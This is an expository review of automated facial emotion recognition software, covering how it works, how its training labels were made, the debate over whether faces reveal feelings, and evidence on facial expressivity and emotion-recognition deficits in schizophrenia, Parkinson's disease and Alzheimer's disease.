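# Automated emotion recognition in people with schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease

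## Feeling an emotion, showing it and recognising it in others

Automated emotion recognition software measures the movements of a person's face on video and outputs either a word such as "happy" or "neutral", or a pair of numbers for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Developers train nearly all such software on people whose faces move in the usual way. Schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease change how faces move, so a reading that would be reasonable for a healthy person can be badly wrong for a patient. These changes are also symptoms, and researchers use the same software to measure them.

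Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease enjoys a joke his daughter tells at dinner, but his face hardly moves and she thinks he is bored. His emotional experience (what he feels) is amusement, which she could learn only by asking him. His expressivity (how much, how often and how strongly his face moves to show emotion) is low. Emotion recognition, as a human ability, means telling what other people feel from their faces. If he has also lost some of this ability, he may not notice that his daughter looks hurt.

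Feeling, showing and recognising emotion can each be impaired while the others remain intact. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* describes an experiment in which Simons and colleagues showed amusing videos to people with Parkinson's disease and to healthy people. The patients' faces were significantly less expressive, yet they reported about as much amusement. Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Story behind the Mask* that people, including relatives, tend to mistake a still face for a sign of negative feelings, and that the stiller a patient's face is, the less interest they show in dealing with the patient.

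People can also report less feeling without showing less on their faces. Ivančík, Čavojská and colleagues (2026), in *Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia*, filmed three-minute getting-to-know-you conversations and scored facial expressions with software. The 38 people with schizophrenia looked more neutral than the 39 neurotypical adults (0.61 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1) but did not report significantly less positive feeling. The 16 autistic adults reported less positive feeling than the neurotypical adults, but their facial expressions did not differ significantly. The researchers found no correlation between facial expression and reported feeling in the people with schizophrenia, though a study of 38 people could miss a modest one.

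People's ability to read emotion in faces is less clearly separate from their ability to show it. Most of the Parkinson's studies that Bianchini and colleagues reviewed found some association between reduced expression and trouble recognising emotion in others. Healthy people also seem to use their own faces to recognise expressions, since they do so less accurately when something restricts their facial movement.

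### The three illnesses

Schizophrenia changes how a person perceives reality. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Schizophrenia* (2025), it affects about 23 million people, or 1 in 345, and most often begins in late adolescence or the twenties. People with the illness may hold fixed false beliefs, hear or see things that are not there, or speak in a jumbled way. Many also have negative symptoms, such as a loss of speech, motivation or interest in company. About 30% of patients show markedly less emotion in their face, voice and gestures, according to *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms*. Clinicians call this blunted affect, or flat affect when it is severe. The WHO fact sheet lists "restricted experience and expression of emotions" as one symptom, but researchers now mostly treat experience and expression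 as two separable domains.

Parkinson's disease is a brain condition that slows movement, gets worse over time and usually occurs in older people. WHO's *Parkinson disease* (2023) describes tremor, rigidity and trouble walking, along with pain, poor sleep and, in many patients, dementia. There is no cure, but levodopa, which raises dopamine levels in the brain, eases the symptoms. *The Burden of Parkinson's Disease Based on the GBD 2021* estimates that 11.8 million people had the disease in 2021, up from 3.5 million in 1992. The disease also causes hypomimia, or facial masking, in which patients blink less, move their brows less and smile more weakly (*Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex*).

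Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, a decline in memory, thinking and the ability to manage daily life. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people were living with dementia in 2021 and that Alzheimer's disease may contribute to 60–70% of cases. Early signs include forgetting recent events, getting lost and struggling to find words. Mood and behaviour sometimes change before memory does, and many patients develop apathy, a loss of motivation and interest that is distinct from depression. In *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026) found conflicting results on facial expression, with some studies reporting reduced expression and others reporting more than in healthy people.

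### Describing a face: action units

Researchers need a way to describe facial movements without presuming what the person feels. The standard one is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks every expression down into numbered action units, each of which is one visible facial movement.

Two of these units make up a full smile. In action unit 6, the cheek raiser, the ring-shaped muscle around the eye contracts and lifts the cheek. In action unit 12, the lip corner puller, a muscle running from the cheekbone to the mouth draws the corners of the lips upwards. Each unit's intensity is scored from 0 (complete relaxation) to 5 (full activation). A broad smile without movement around the eyes might be scored 4 for unit 12 and 0 for unit 6.

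Identifying an emotion from that record requires a rule, for instance that units 6 and 12 together mean happiness, or that a wrinkled nose with lowered lip corners and a lowered lower lip means disgust. This matters a great deal with patients, because the record of movement can be accurate even when the rule no longer holds. Trained coders used to do all of this work by eye, and programs such as OpenFace and FaceReader now do much of it automatically.

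### Spontaneous and posed expressions

A spontaneous expression arises by itself, as when someone laughs at a film. A posed one is deliberate, like a smile for a photographer. Much research on smiles has looked for this difference around the eyes. In the experiment reported in *The Duchenne smile* (1990), people watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone while researchers recorded their faces, their brain activity and what they said they felt. Smiles that included the eye muscle came more often during the pleasant films and went with reports of positive emotion, and other smiles did not. Later measurements suggest that the difference is one of degree. In *Differences in Facial Expressions between Spontaneous and Posed Smiles*, action unit 6 (raised cheeks) was stronger in spontaneous smiles and action unit 12 (raised lip corners) in posed ones. According to the same paper, about a fifth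 of people can move the eye region at will, so a raised cheek does not prove that a smile is spontaneous.

The usual explanation is that the brain controls the face through two pathways. According to *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, spontaneous smiles start in areas below the cortex and posed smiles in the motor cortex. Evidence from brain injuries supports this explanation. Patients with damage to the motor areas often cannot move the face on command but still smile when something amuses them, while damage to the thalamus or the insula, among other places, can weaken emotional expression.

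The separation is probably less strict than this account suggests. In *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy*, Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) recorded cortical activity in macaques as they made facial gestures. According to Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions*, higher and lower cortical regions both took part in both kinds of expression, but activity changed within milliseconds in the primary motor cortex and far more slowly in the cingulate cortex. These findings come from monkeys and do not overturn the evidence from human injuries, but they make it unsafe to assume that an illness will spare one kind of expression entirely.

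The distinction matters in practice in Parkinson's disease, which affects spontaneous expression most. Early studies found that patients could still imitate expressions fairly well, but later studies of posed expression have had conflicting results. A researcher who films patients smiling on request may therefore reach different conclusions about the disease from one who films them watching a comedy.

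### How clinicians rate a face today

For Parkinson's disease most clinicians and researchers use one item of one scale, item 3.2 of the MDS-UPDRS. Under the instructions of the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society (2008), the examiner watches the seated patient for ten seconds, both silent and talking, and attends to blinking, loss of expression, spontaneous smiling and parted lips. The examiner then gives a whole number:

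| Score | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal expression |
| 1 | Less blinking, and no other change |
| 2 | Less blinking and fewer movements around the mouth, such as spontaneous smiles; lips closed |
| 3 | Masked face, with the lips parted some of the time when the mouth is at rest |
| 4 | Masked face, with the lips parted most of the time when the mouth is at rest |

The rule for the whole motor examination is to "rate what you see", whatever the cause, so the examiner scores a face weakened by a stroke as it appears. On this item, only blinking separates a score of 0 from a score of 1, yet even a healthy person blinks only a few times in ten seconds. A patient with an almost immobile face who keeps the lips closed cannot score above 2.

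Examiners agree poorly when they score facial expressivity. Cannavacciuolo, Paparella and colleagues (2023), in *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson’s and Alzheimer’s disease*, asked fifteen neurologists to score one-minute videos of 72 resting faces without knowing the diagnoses. A third of the people had Parkinson's, a third had Alzheimer's and a third were healthy. Agreement was 0.03 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the usual form of the statistic treats a 1 against a 2 as being as complete a disagreement as a 0 against a 4, and because the neurologists did not see the people talk.

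When the fifteen scores were combined, both groups of patients still had higher medians than the healthy group. But the median was 2 or more for 6 of the 24 healthy people and 14 of the 24 people with Alzheimer's disease, so a raised score does not prove that someone has Parkinson's disease. Raters also disagreed in an earlier study by Richards, Marder, Cote and Mayeux (1994), whose results *Motor function in Parkinson's disease and supranuclear palsy* summarises. Three experienced neurologists using the older version of the scale agreed well on gait and tremor at rest, but poorly on the immobile face.

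The scale is also coarse. *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* (Koyak, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) points to floor and ceiling effects, where patients bunch at the ends of the scale, and to unequal steps, so going from 1 to 2 may not be the same change as going from 2 to 3. Of its 34 patients, 12 scored 0, 17 scored 2 and only five had any other score. The floor effect is a problem because hypomimia can precede a Parkinson's diagnosis by up to ten years in people with a particular sleep disorder, and the earliest changes are the most likely to score 0. It is unclear how well the score follows treatment. Bianchini and colleagues write that no study has examined this, although they also describe 89 patients who scored lower on their medication than off it.

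Psychiatrists rate blunted affect through an interview. Kilian, Asmal and colleagues (2015), in *Instruments Measuring Blunted Affect in Schizophrenia*, compared ten instruments, which take 15 to 30 minutes on average, and found no gold standard among them. Most cover the face, the voice and gestures. The CAINS (Clinical Assessment Interview for Negative Symptoms) and the BNSS (Brief Negative Symptom Scale) score these separately, while the widely used Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) combines them into one item, so it gives no separate score for the face. The NSA-16 puts the range of emotion that a patient reports feeling and the ability to display emotion on demand under the same heading, which mixes experience with expression, and posed expression with spontaneous expression.

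Raters agree much better on these instruments than on item 3.2, with reliability between 0.75 and 0.92 for the blunted-affect parts of the BNSS, CAINS and PANSS, although these figures are not directly comparable with Fleiss' kappa. Self-rating works badly. In the self-report version of the CAINS, answers to the questions about expression correlated weakly with one another (an internal consistency of 0.44), and its developers suspect that patients have limited awareness of how much emotion they show.

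The limits of interview scales are mostly ones of time and setting. Facial expressions last seconds, but a rating covers half an hour. Daniel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale and Challenges for a New Instrument for Remote Measurement*, give the example of a patient who shows too little happiness and anger during an interview but too much fear and sadness. A single score hides these differences. Patients may also behave differently in the artificial setting of a clinic than in daily life. There are no norms to compare a patient with, because how much expression is appropriate varies with the situation and the culture.

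A low score also does not show the cause. Depression can look much like blunted affect, though scores on the instruments correlate only weakly with depression scales, which suggests that raters can mostly tell the two apart. Drug effects are harder to distinguish from blunted affect. Antipsychotics can cause a form of parkinsonism, and Kilian and colleagues note that the still face it produces is clinically indistinguishable from the blunted affect of schizophrenia.

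### From feeling to decision

Five steps lead from a person's emotion to someone else's response. The person feels something, and their face moves or fails to move. An observer or a camera measures the movement, and a person or a program labels it, for example as "sad" or "blunted". Someone then makes a decision, which might be a diagnosis, a change of dose, or a carer leaving the patient alone for the afternoon.

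Software can measure reduced facial movement as a sign of illness, and that measurement can inform a decision without any claim about what the patient feels. Software can also be used to infer the patient's feelings from the face, but this relies on the link between feeling and facial movement, which these illnesses weaken or alter.

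## How software turns a video of a face into an emotion label

Most programs treat a video as a series of still pictures. They put every frame through the same steps, from finding the face to scoring its expression, and then reduce thousands of frame scores to a few numbers for the whole recording.

### From a frame to a set of scores

First a neural network searches the frame and draws a box around any area that looks like a face. The program then locates the facial landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the mouth and eyes. FaceReader, a commercial program from the Dutch company Noldus, places almost 500 of them, according to its *FaceReader methodology note*. The free toolkit OpenFace places up to 98. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network estimates the likelihood that each landmark lies at each spot, and the program then takes the average position,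 weighted by those likelihoods. On a standard set of photographs, the average error was 2.87% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, down from 5.20% in version 2.0. On an adult face that is roughly 2.5 millimetres, which is small compared with the movement in a broad smile but not compared with that in the faint smile of a person with hypomimia.

A tilted head or a step back from the camera shifts the landmarks as much as an expression does, so the program has to remove those shifts. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, rotated each photograph to level the eyes, cropped it to a square and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. Programs that work with coordinates make equivalent corrections with arithmetic. The pipeline in *A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) subtracts the position of the nose tip from every landmark and divides by the distance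 from forehead to chin. On a face 200 pixels long, a mouth corner 30 pixels to the right of the nose tip and 40 below it becomes (0.15, 0.20). Those coordinates stay the same when the person leans back and the face shrinks to 100 pixels in the image.

A turned head is harder to correct because part of the face is hidden. In tests by Hu and colleagues, one specialised emotion network's accuracy fell from 63% on nearly frontal faces to 57% on faces turned by more than 45 degrees, while OpenFace 3.0's fell only from 60% to 59%. Some of the networks in Wang's study also lost accuracy quickly when the crop left more space around the face than in their training photographs.

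Once the face is straight, some programs score its action units and apply a rule to name the emotion. Others pass the picture to a neural network that outputs emotions directly. FaceReader's network classifies emotions from the pixels and scores 20 action units separately, so its "happy" score is not a sum of the cheek and lip scores and does not show which movements produced it. OpenFace 2.0 output landmarks, action units and gaze direction but no emotions, and version 3.0 added classification into eight emotions. A clinician who only wants to measure reduced movement can use the action units without an emotion label.

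Action-unit scores contain errors. Researchers usually evaluate them with the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's detections that were correct with the share of real movements it detected. A perfect score is 1. OpenFace 3.0 scored about 0.6 on two sets of laboratory videos. FaceReader 10 scored 0.83 and 0.80 on photographs of posed expressions, according to Noldus' *FaceReader 10*. Because the programs were tested on different material, these scores do not show which one is better.

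### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of an emotion network produces one raw score per emotion, which can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for emotion i, n is the number of emotions on the list, and exp(z) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose a network with three options gives a faintly smiling face these scores:

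| Emotion | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 |
| Sad | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.24 |
| Happy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 11.11 = 0.09 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so raw scores of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities. They always add up to 1, even when none of the listed emotions fits. If a woman is bored and boredom is not on the list, the formula still divides the whole probability among neutral, sad and happy. FaceReader instead gives each expression its own intensity between 0 and 1, and the intensities need not add up to 1.

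A confidence threshold leaves doubtful frames unlabelled. With a threshold of 0.6 the frame above counts as neutral, and with 0.7 it gets no label. Raising the threshold normally removes errors, provided that the network is well calibrated, meaning that frames with a probability of 0.7 carry the right label about 70% of the time. It also removes data. Faint and mixed expressions tend to go first, so the summary of a recording relies more on the clearest ones. FaceReader also shows a quality bar, described in Noldus' *FaceReader technical specifications*, but this indicates how well the program has modelled the face, not its confidence in the emotion label.

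### From frames to a recording

At 30 frames a second, a ten-minute interview yields 18,000 sets of scores. Jiang, Luskus and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing computer vision for facial behavior analysis in schizophrenia studies*, reviewed 17 studies and found that many summarized such scores by taking the average or variance of each one over the recording. Others used the share of frames in which an action unit appeared, the share of neutral frames as a measure of flat expression, or the number of changes from one emotion to another.

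The statistic used to summarize the scores can change the result. Suppose one man smiles at an intensity of 0.8 for a tenth of an interview and not at all for the rest, while another smiles faintly, at 0.08, throughout. Both average 0.08, so the mean doesn't distinguish the animated face from the nearly still one. The standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies, is 0.24 for the first man and 0 for the second.

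Some networks combine frames before they choose a label. The models in the *Privacy-Aware* benchmark took five frames at a time, or two and a half seconds of video at two frames a second. The best model chose the right emotion out of six in 58% of cases when tested on actors who were not in its training data. All the models did best on happiness, at around 80%, and the better ones reached only about 48% on sadness.

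Many programs also correct for the individual's resting face. In FaceReader's participant calibration, the user supplies images in which the person looks neutral. If the most neutral of them scores 0.3 for anger, the program counts anger only above 0.3. Continuous calibration uses the person's running average instead, so it needs no neutral image. However, an expression that lasts the whole session becomes part of the baseline, so someone who is sad and looks sad for an hour would gradually register as less sad.

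Scores also depend on the version of the software. Noldus recommends using one version of FaceReader throughout a project because version 10 uses new methods. Between versions 9 and 10, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 97.2% on one set of posed photographs and fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on another. Some products are also withdrawn. iMotions (2026), which sells software for behavioural research, announced in February that it would discontinue the expression program FACET. A clinic that follows patients for years could mistake the effect of new software for a change in a patient's condition.

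### FaceReader's valence and arousal

FaceReader condenses its emotion scores into a single valence figure, and Noldus gives the definition:

valence = happy − the highest of (sad, angry, scared, disgusted)

The program calculates valence by subtracting the strongest of the four negative emotions from happiness. If happy is 0.8, sad 0.2, angry 0, scared 0.3 and disgusted 0.2, valence is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Subtracting the sum of all four would give 0.1. The formula omits surprise, because it can be pleasant or unpleasant, and also omits contempt. Happiness is the only positive emotion in the formula, so a person who feels proud or relieved can score above zero only by looking happy.

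Arousal is the average of the three highest values among the 20 action units, with closed eyes counted in reverse, so it measures how active the face is. A frightened patient whose face hardly moves would get a low arousal score and a valence near zero. A contented patient whose resting face scores 0.2 for sadness would get a valence of −0.2.

### Where the labels come from

A network needs thousands of labeled faces before it can score new ones. Most researchers take the labeled faces from two collections of internet photographs, AffectNet and RAF-DB.

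Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built the AffectNet dataset by entering 1,250 phrases, such as "joyful girl" and "astonished senior", into three search engines in six languages, which gave them more than a million faces. The search phrases were unreliable labels. Of the images returned for sadness, people judged 16% to be sad and 27% to be happy. The researchers so hired 12 annotators, who labelled about 450,000 images. For each image, the annotator chose one of eight expressions (neutral, happy, sad, surprised, afraid, disgusted, angry or contemptuous) or marked it as none of these, uncertain or not a face. The annotators also rated each expression's valence and arousal.

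Most images had only one annotator because time and money were limited. Two people independently labelled 36,000 images and agreed on 60.7% of them. They agreed well on happy faces but poorly on neutral ones. When one annotator chose neutral, the other also chose neutral only 51% of the time and chose sad 9% of the time. This makes the labels a weak basis for software meant to read faces with little movement.

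In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) picked 800 images that looked confusing and asked 13 people to relabel them. Of the votes, 83% differed from the original label, mostly in favour of neutral or happy. Because the images were chosen for looking confusing, this figure is a poor guide to the collection as a whole. The 13 people agreed much more closely on valence (how positive or negative the expression was) than on the name of the emotion.

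RAF-DB is smaller, with about 30,000 photographs from Flickr, but each was labelled around 40 times. Li, Deng and Du (2017), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, gave 315 students and university staff an hour's training and asked them to pick the most apparent of seven expressions. An algorithm then estimated each annotator's reliability and weighted their votes by it. An emotion counts as a label if it gets more than the average number of votes per emotion. Ignoring the weights, 40 votes over seven emotions average 5.7, so a photograph with 25 votes for happy, 10 for surprised and 5 for neutral becomes "happily surprised". With 30 votes for happy and 5 each for surprised and neutral, it becomes "happy", and the label that most researchers use doesn't reflect the other ten votes.

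*AffectNet+* (2024) proposes a remedy for this loss: giving each image several emotions, each with its own degree of confidence.

Training passes these judgements on to the software. For each photograph, the procedure penalises the network by −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the annotators' label. In the softmax example, the penalty is 0.41 if the label is "neutral" and 2.41 if it is "happy". The procedure adjusts the network to reduce these penalties. The calculation does not include what the person in the photograph felt, which nobody recorded. *RAF-AU Database* (2020), which adds action units to RAF-DB photographs, makes the same point about any face downloaded from the internet. Noldus says FaceReader detects happiness where human viewers would see it, whether or not the person is acting.

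Datasets labelled by onlookers also contain many posed expressions. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) judged 46.5% of a sample from AffectNet and 35.3% of a sample from RAF-DB to be posed. They relied on rough signs of posing, such as a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor or a plain studio background, and sampled each emotion equally, so the true shares may differ. They also tested two networks, one trained on each dataset, on a third set of faces. Among the faces that the networks labelled with a negative emotion, 23% of those that observers had classed as White were smiling, compared with 33% of those classed as Black and 38% of those classed as Southeast Asian. It is unclear from the audit whether the annotators' judgements or a shortage of Black and Southeast Asian faces caused the difference.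 RAF-DB's makers report that 77% of the people in it are Caucasian.

Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing the test set. FaceReader scored 97.2% and 98.7% on expressions that people posed on request, while OpenFace 3.0 matched AffectNet's labels 60% of the time and the free toolkit LibreFace 49%. A simple classifier that Li and colleagues trained on posed laboratory faces got only 39% of RAF-DB's faces right. Accuracy is lower on internet photographs partly because the labels are noisy and partly because the software makes mistakes. Wang found that all five networks tested made more mistakes on older faces.

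### Asking a general AI model

General multimodal AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do the same task from a written request. A user uploads a photograph or some frames of a video and asks which of seven emotions the face shows. The model converts the image into numerical codes, processes them together with the words of the request and writes an answer a fragment at a time. The user doesn't need to crop the face or train a classifier, and can change the list of emotions by editing the request. The model can also take the surroundings into account, such as a hospital bed or a birthday cake. If the user asks for a confidence level, the model writes a number as part of its text, and that number may be poorly calibrated. The answer may also change with the wording of the request. These models learned about faces largely from pictures and text that people put online,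 so their answers, too, are based mostly on how onlookers describe faces.

### Do faces reveal feelings?

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate three questions that researchers often confuse: what expressions people produce, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others respond to an expression's appearance, regardless of what the person feels. Software trained on onlookers' labels models only the last of these. Its output can indicate feelings only if onlookers are usually right, and psychologists disagree about how often they can be right.

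In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but argued that this is not enough to infer a feeling from a face. An expression must also be reliable, meaning it usually appears when the emotion does, and specific, meaning it seldom appears otherwise. Suppose 30 of 100 angry people scowl, and so do 30 of 100 people who are concentrating hard. A scowl then doesn't help tell the two groups apart. They also found that expressions of the same emotion vary across cultures, across situations and among people in the same situation.

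Even professional actors vary in how they express an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. The actors were portraying emotions, not necessarily feeling them, so the result is more relevant to the idea of a standard expression than to spontaneous expressions.

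*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's facial expressions with the feelings they reported. On a scale where 1 means that an emotion and its predicted expression always occur together, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

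Defenders of the link drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) points out that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the pooled effects from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. The figure of 0.30 may also be too low, because random error in people's reports of their feelings or in researchers' measurements of their faces weakens the correlation between the two.

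Both sides can be right because they use the number for different purposes. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect faces, but a poor basis for judging what one person feels. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, then out of two people chosen at random, the one with the stronger expression also has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

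The defenders' best evidence comes from a much larger experiment that went beyond the six standard expressions. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotionally evocative videos and reported at least 21 distinct kinds of feeling. The average facial response to a video was a very accurate predictor of the average feeling, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, although many Japanese expressions were subtler. But averaging over many viewers cancels out individual differences, and individuals in the study varied a great deal. A program that watches a single patient cannot average over many people, and if the patient's face moves much less than most people's, averaging more frames of that face will not correct the error.

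## How well patients recognise emotion in other people's faces

Researchers usually test how well people recognise emotion using photographs of faces and a list of words. In the Ekman 60 Faces test, ten actors each pose anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and the person taking the test picks one of the six words for each picture. Someone guessing would get about 10 of the 60 right. On average, people with schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease do worse on such tests than healthy people.

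Studies use different tests, so researchers compare their results with a standardised effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If d is 0.5, the average patient scores below about 69% of healthy people, and if d is 1, below about 84%. Even when d is 1, some patients score higher than most healthy people.

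### Schizophrenia

*Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Mewton, Dawel and colleagues, 2024), the main meta-analysis, pools 104 articles and reports a deficit in recognising emotion of d = 0.74. This means the average patient scores below about 77% of healthy people. Two older meta-analyses found larger deficits, 0.85 and 0.91, for schizophrenia itself, whereas the newer one includes milder related conditions.

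People with schizophrenia do worse on most cognitive tests, so a low score on an emotion test does not by itself show a specific problem with emotion. Mewton and colleagues therefore used only studies that also tested some other judgement about faces, such as a person's age, gender or identity. The deficit on these other tests was 0.55. Most of the difficulty therefore applies to faces in general, but patients have some extra difficulty with emotion. This extra deficit was about the same in mild and severe illness, and it did not shrink significantly when patients and healthy people were alike in intelligence or education. It disappeared in studies whose comparison test required people to memorise faces, probably because poor memory lowered the patients' scores on that test too. The extra deficit could also arise because emotion tests measure ability more precisely than the other tests, which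 would produce a larger gap even if the underlying deficits were equal.

Photographs are a poor imitation of real faces, which move. Muros, García and colleagues (2021), in *Facial Affect Recognition by Patients with Schizophrenia Using Human Avatars*, showed two-second animations to 56 outpatients and 56 healthy people, who chose among six emotions and "neutral". The patients were right 71.6% of the time and the healthy group 90.0%. These were the largest gaps:

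| Expression | Patients correct | Healthy people correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 45.5% | 76.6% |
| Disgust | 61.4% | 88.4% |
| Sadness | 60.3% | 85.3% |
| Joy | 76.8% | 97.1% |

Patients were worst at recognising fear, but healthy people also found it hard. Studies disagree about whether schizophrenia affects recognition of some emotions more than others. In *Reading body and face language in male schizophrenia*, Resch, Sokolov and colleagues (2026) cite one study that found trouble mainly with fear and anger, another that found recognition of those two unimpaired, and a third that found trouble with happiness and surprise. They suggest that patients with severe cognitive problems do worse on every emotion, while those with milder illness have trouble with only a few.

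Their own experiment, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, tested 28 men with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 28 healthy men of similar age. Each film showed a face as 50 moving white dots, or a walking body as 15, so viewers had to rely almost entirely on movement. The men judged whether a face was happy or angry, and whether a walker was angry or neutral, so guessing would give 50%. The patients got 59% of the faces right, against 76% for the healthy men (d = 1.88), and 55% of the bodies, against 63% (d = 0.82). The deficit for faces was similar for happiness and anger. *Schizophrenia is linked to broad difficulty reading emotions from body language* (Hedrih, 2026), a November news report on the experiment, contrasts this broad difficulty with the effects of depression and bipolar disorder, which tend to impair recognition of particular emotions, such as sadness.

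The effect for faces is more than twice as large as in the meta-analysis, partly because the healthy men's scores were unusually close together, which inflates d. All the patients came from hospital wards, and 27 of the 28 were taking medication. The result for bodies is weaker than it looks, since even the healthy men recognised angry walkers only about half the time. The men judged the dot films only for emotion, and other studies have found that people with schizophrenia have trouble telling which way a dot figure is facing. Some of the deficit could therefore come from difficulty seeing movement.

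Resch and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia who were better at recognising emotion in faces also tended to be better at recognising it in bodies (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation in healthy men was 0.28, which was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the link exists only in schizophrenia. But with 28 men in each group, a difference of that size between two correlations could easily arise by chance.

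### Parkinson's disease

The deficit is somewhat smaller in Parkinson's disease. Coundouris, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Social perceptual function in Parkinson's disease*, combined 79 studies and found g = −0.57 (negative values mean patients did worse). The average patient scores below about 72% of healthy people. On tests that ask people to identify the emotion, g was −0.65. The deficit was almost identical when patients judged emotion from a voice, so poor eyesight cannot be the main cause.

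*Social cognition in Parkinson's disease* (Yeshua, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger review, found more mixed results. Among its 191 studies, about half of those comparing total scores on face tests found a significant deficit, and the rest did not. This is consistent with a moderate deficit, because the average study of emotion recognition had 31 patients, and a comparison of 31 patients with 31 healthy people would detect a gap of 0.57 only about 60% of the time. The studies that found a deficit tended to be larger, and their patients had been ill for longer.

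Patients have the most trouble recognising unpleasant emotions. Yeshua and colleagues found a significant deficit for anger in 50% of the studies that reported it, for fear in 44%, for sadness in 41% and for disgust in 32%. For happy faces, 91% of studies found no difference between healthy people and patients on their medication. Recognition of happiness may seem unaffected partly because happiness is usually the only clearly pleasant option, and a small loss would not show up on a test that nearly everyone passes.

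The deficit in recognising emotion also appears in studies that exclude people with dementia, so general mental decline may explain some of it but not all. *Social cognition assessment in Chinese adults with mild cognitive impairment*, a review, describes a study by Chiang and colleagues of 42 patients with Parkinson's disease and mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. The patients had trouble recognising only disgust, and attention partly accounted for the link between that trouble and weaker planning and self-control.

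The effect of treatment is unclear. Coundouris and colleagues found larger deficits in patients taking dopamine drugs and in those with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes ease the movement symptoms. These patients have often had the disease for longer, so the treatment may not be the cause. In one experiment in *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, only patients off their medication had trouble recognising disgust.

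### Alzheimer's disease

The evidence on Alzheimer's disease is thinner. The meta-analysis *Social cognition in mild cognitive impairment and dementia* compared people with Alzheimer's dementia with people who had amnestic mild cognitive impairment, whose memory is failing but who still live largely independently. Those with dementia recognised emotions less well (d = −0.61). The gap between people with dementia and healthy people is probably larger, because people with amnestic impairment may already recognise emotions less well than they once did. *Social cognition and social functioning in patients with amnestic mild cognitive impairment* found that both groups of patients did worse than healthy people, whether the expressions were faint or strong.

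In *Behavioral and Neuroimaging Evidence for Facial Emotion Recognition in Elderly Korean Adults*, the 33 healthy people scored 3.32 on average and the 32 people with Alzheimer's disease scored 2.66, a difference of about one standard deviation. The deficit was significant for negative emotions but not for positive ones. The patients' average for positive emotions was still about 0.6 of a standard deviation lower, a gap the study was too small to detect reliably. The 13 people with frontotemporal dementia, a rarer illness that often changes personality first, had the lowest total score.

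Sadness may be the first emotion to become hard to recognise. The review of Chinese adults describes a study by Chuang and colleagues of 31 people with amnestic impairment, 18 with very mild Alzheimer's disease and 27 healthy older adults. Both patient groups had trouble recognising sadness but little trouble with the other emotions. They tended to mistake sad young faces for angry ones and sad old faces for neutral ones.

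In Alzheimer's disease, it is harder to tell how much general cognitive decline accounts for these errors, because choosing a word from a list itself takes memory, attention and language. Buçgün, Korkmaz and Güleç Öyekçin (2024), in *Facial emotion recognition is associated with executive functions and depression scores*, tested 37 patients with mild or moderate disease. Recognition was associated with executive function (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a response) and with depression scores, but not with the stage of dementia. A clinician therefore cannot infer from the stage alone how well a patient recognises emotion in faces.

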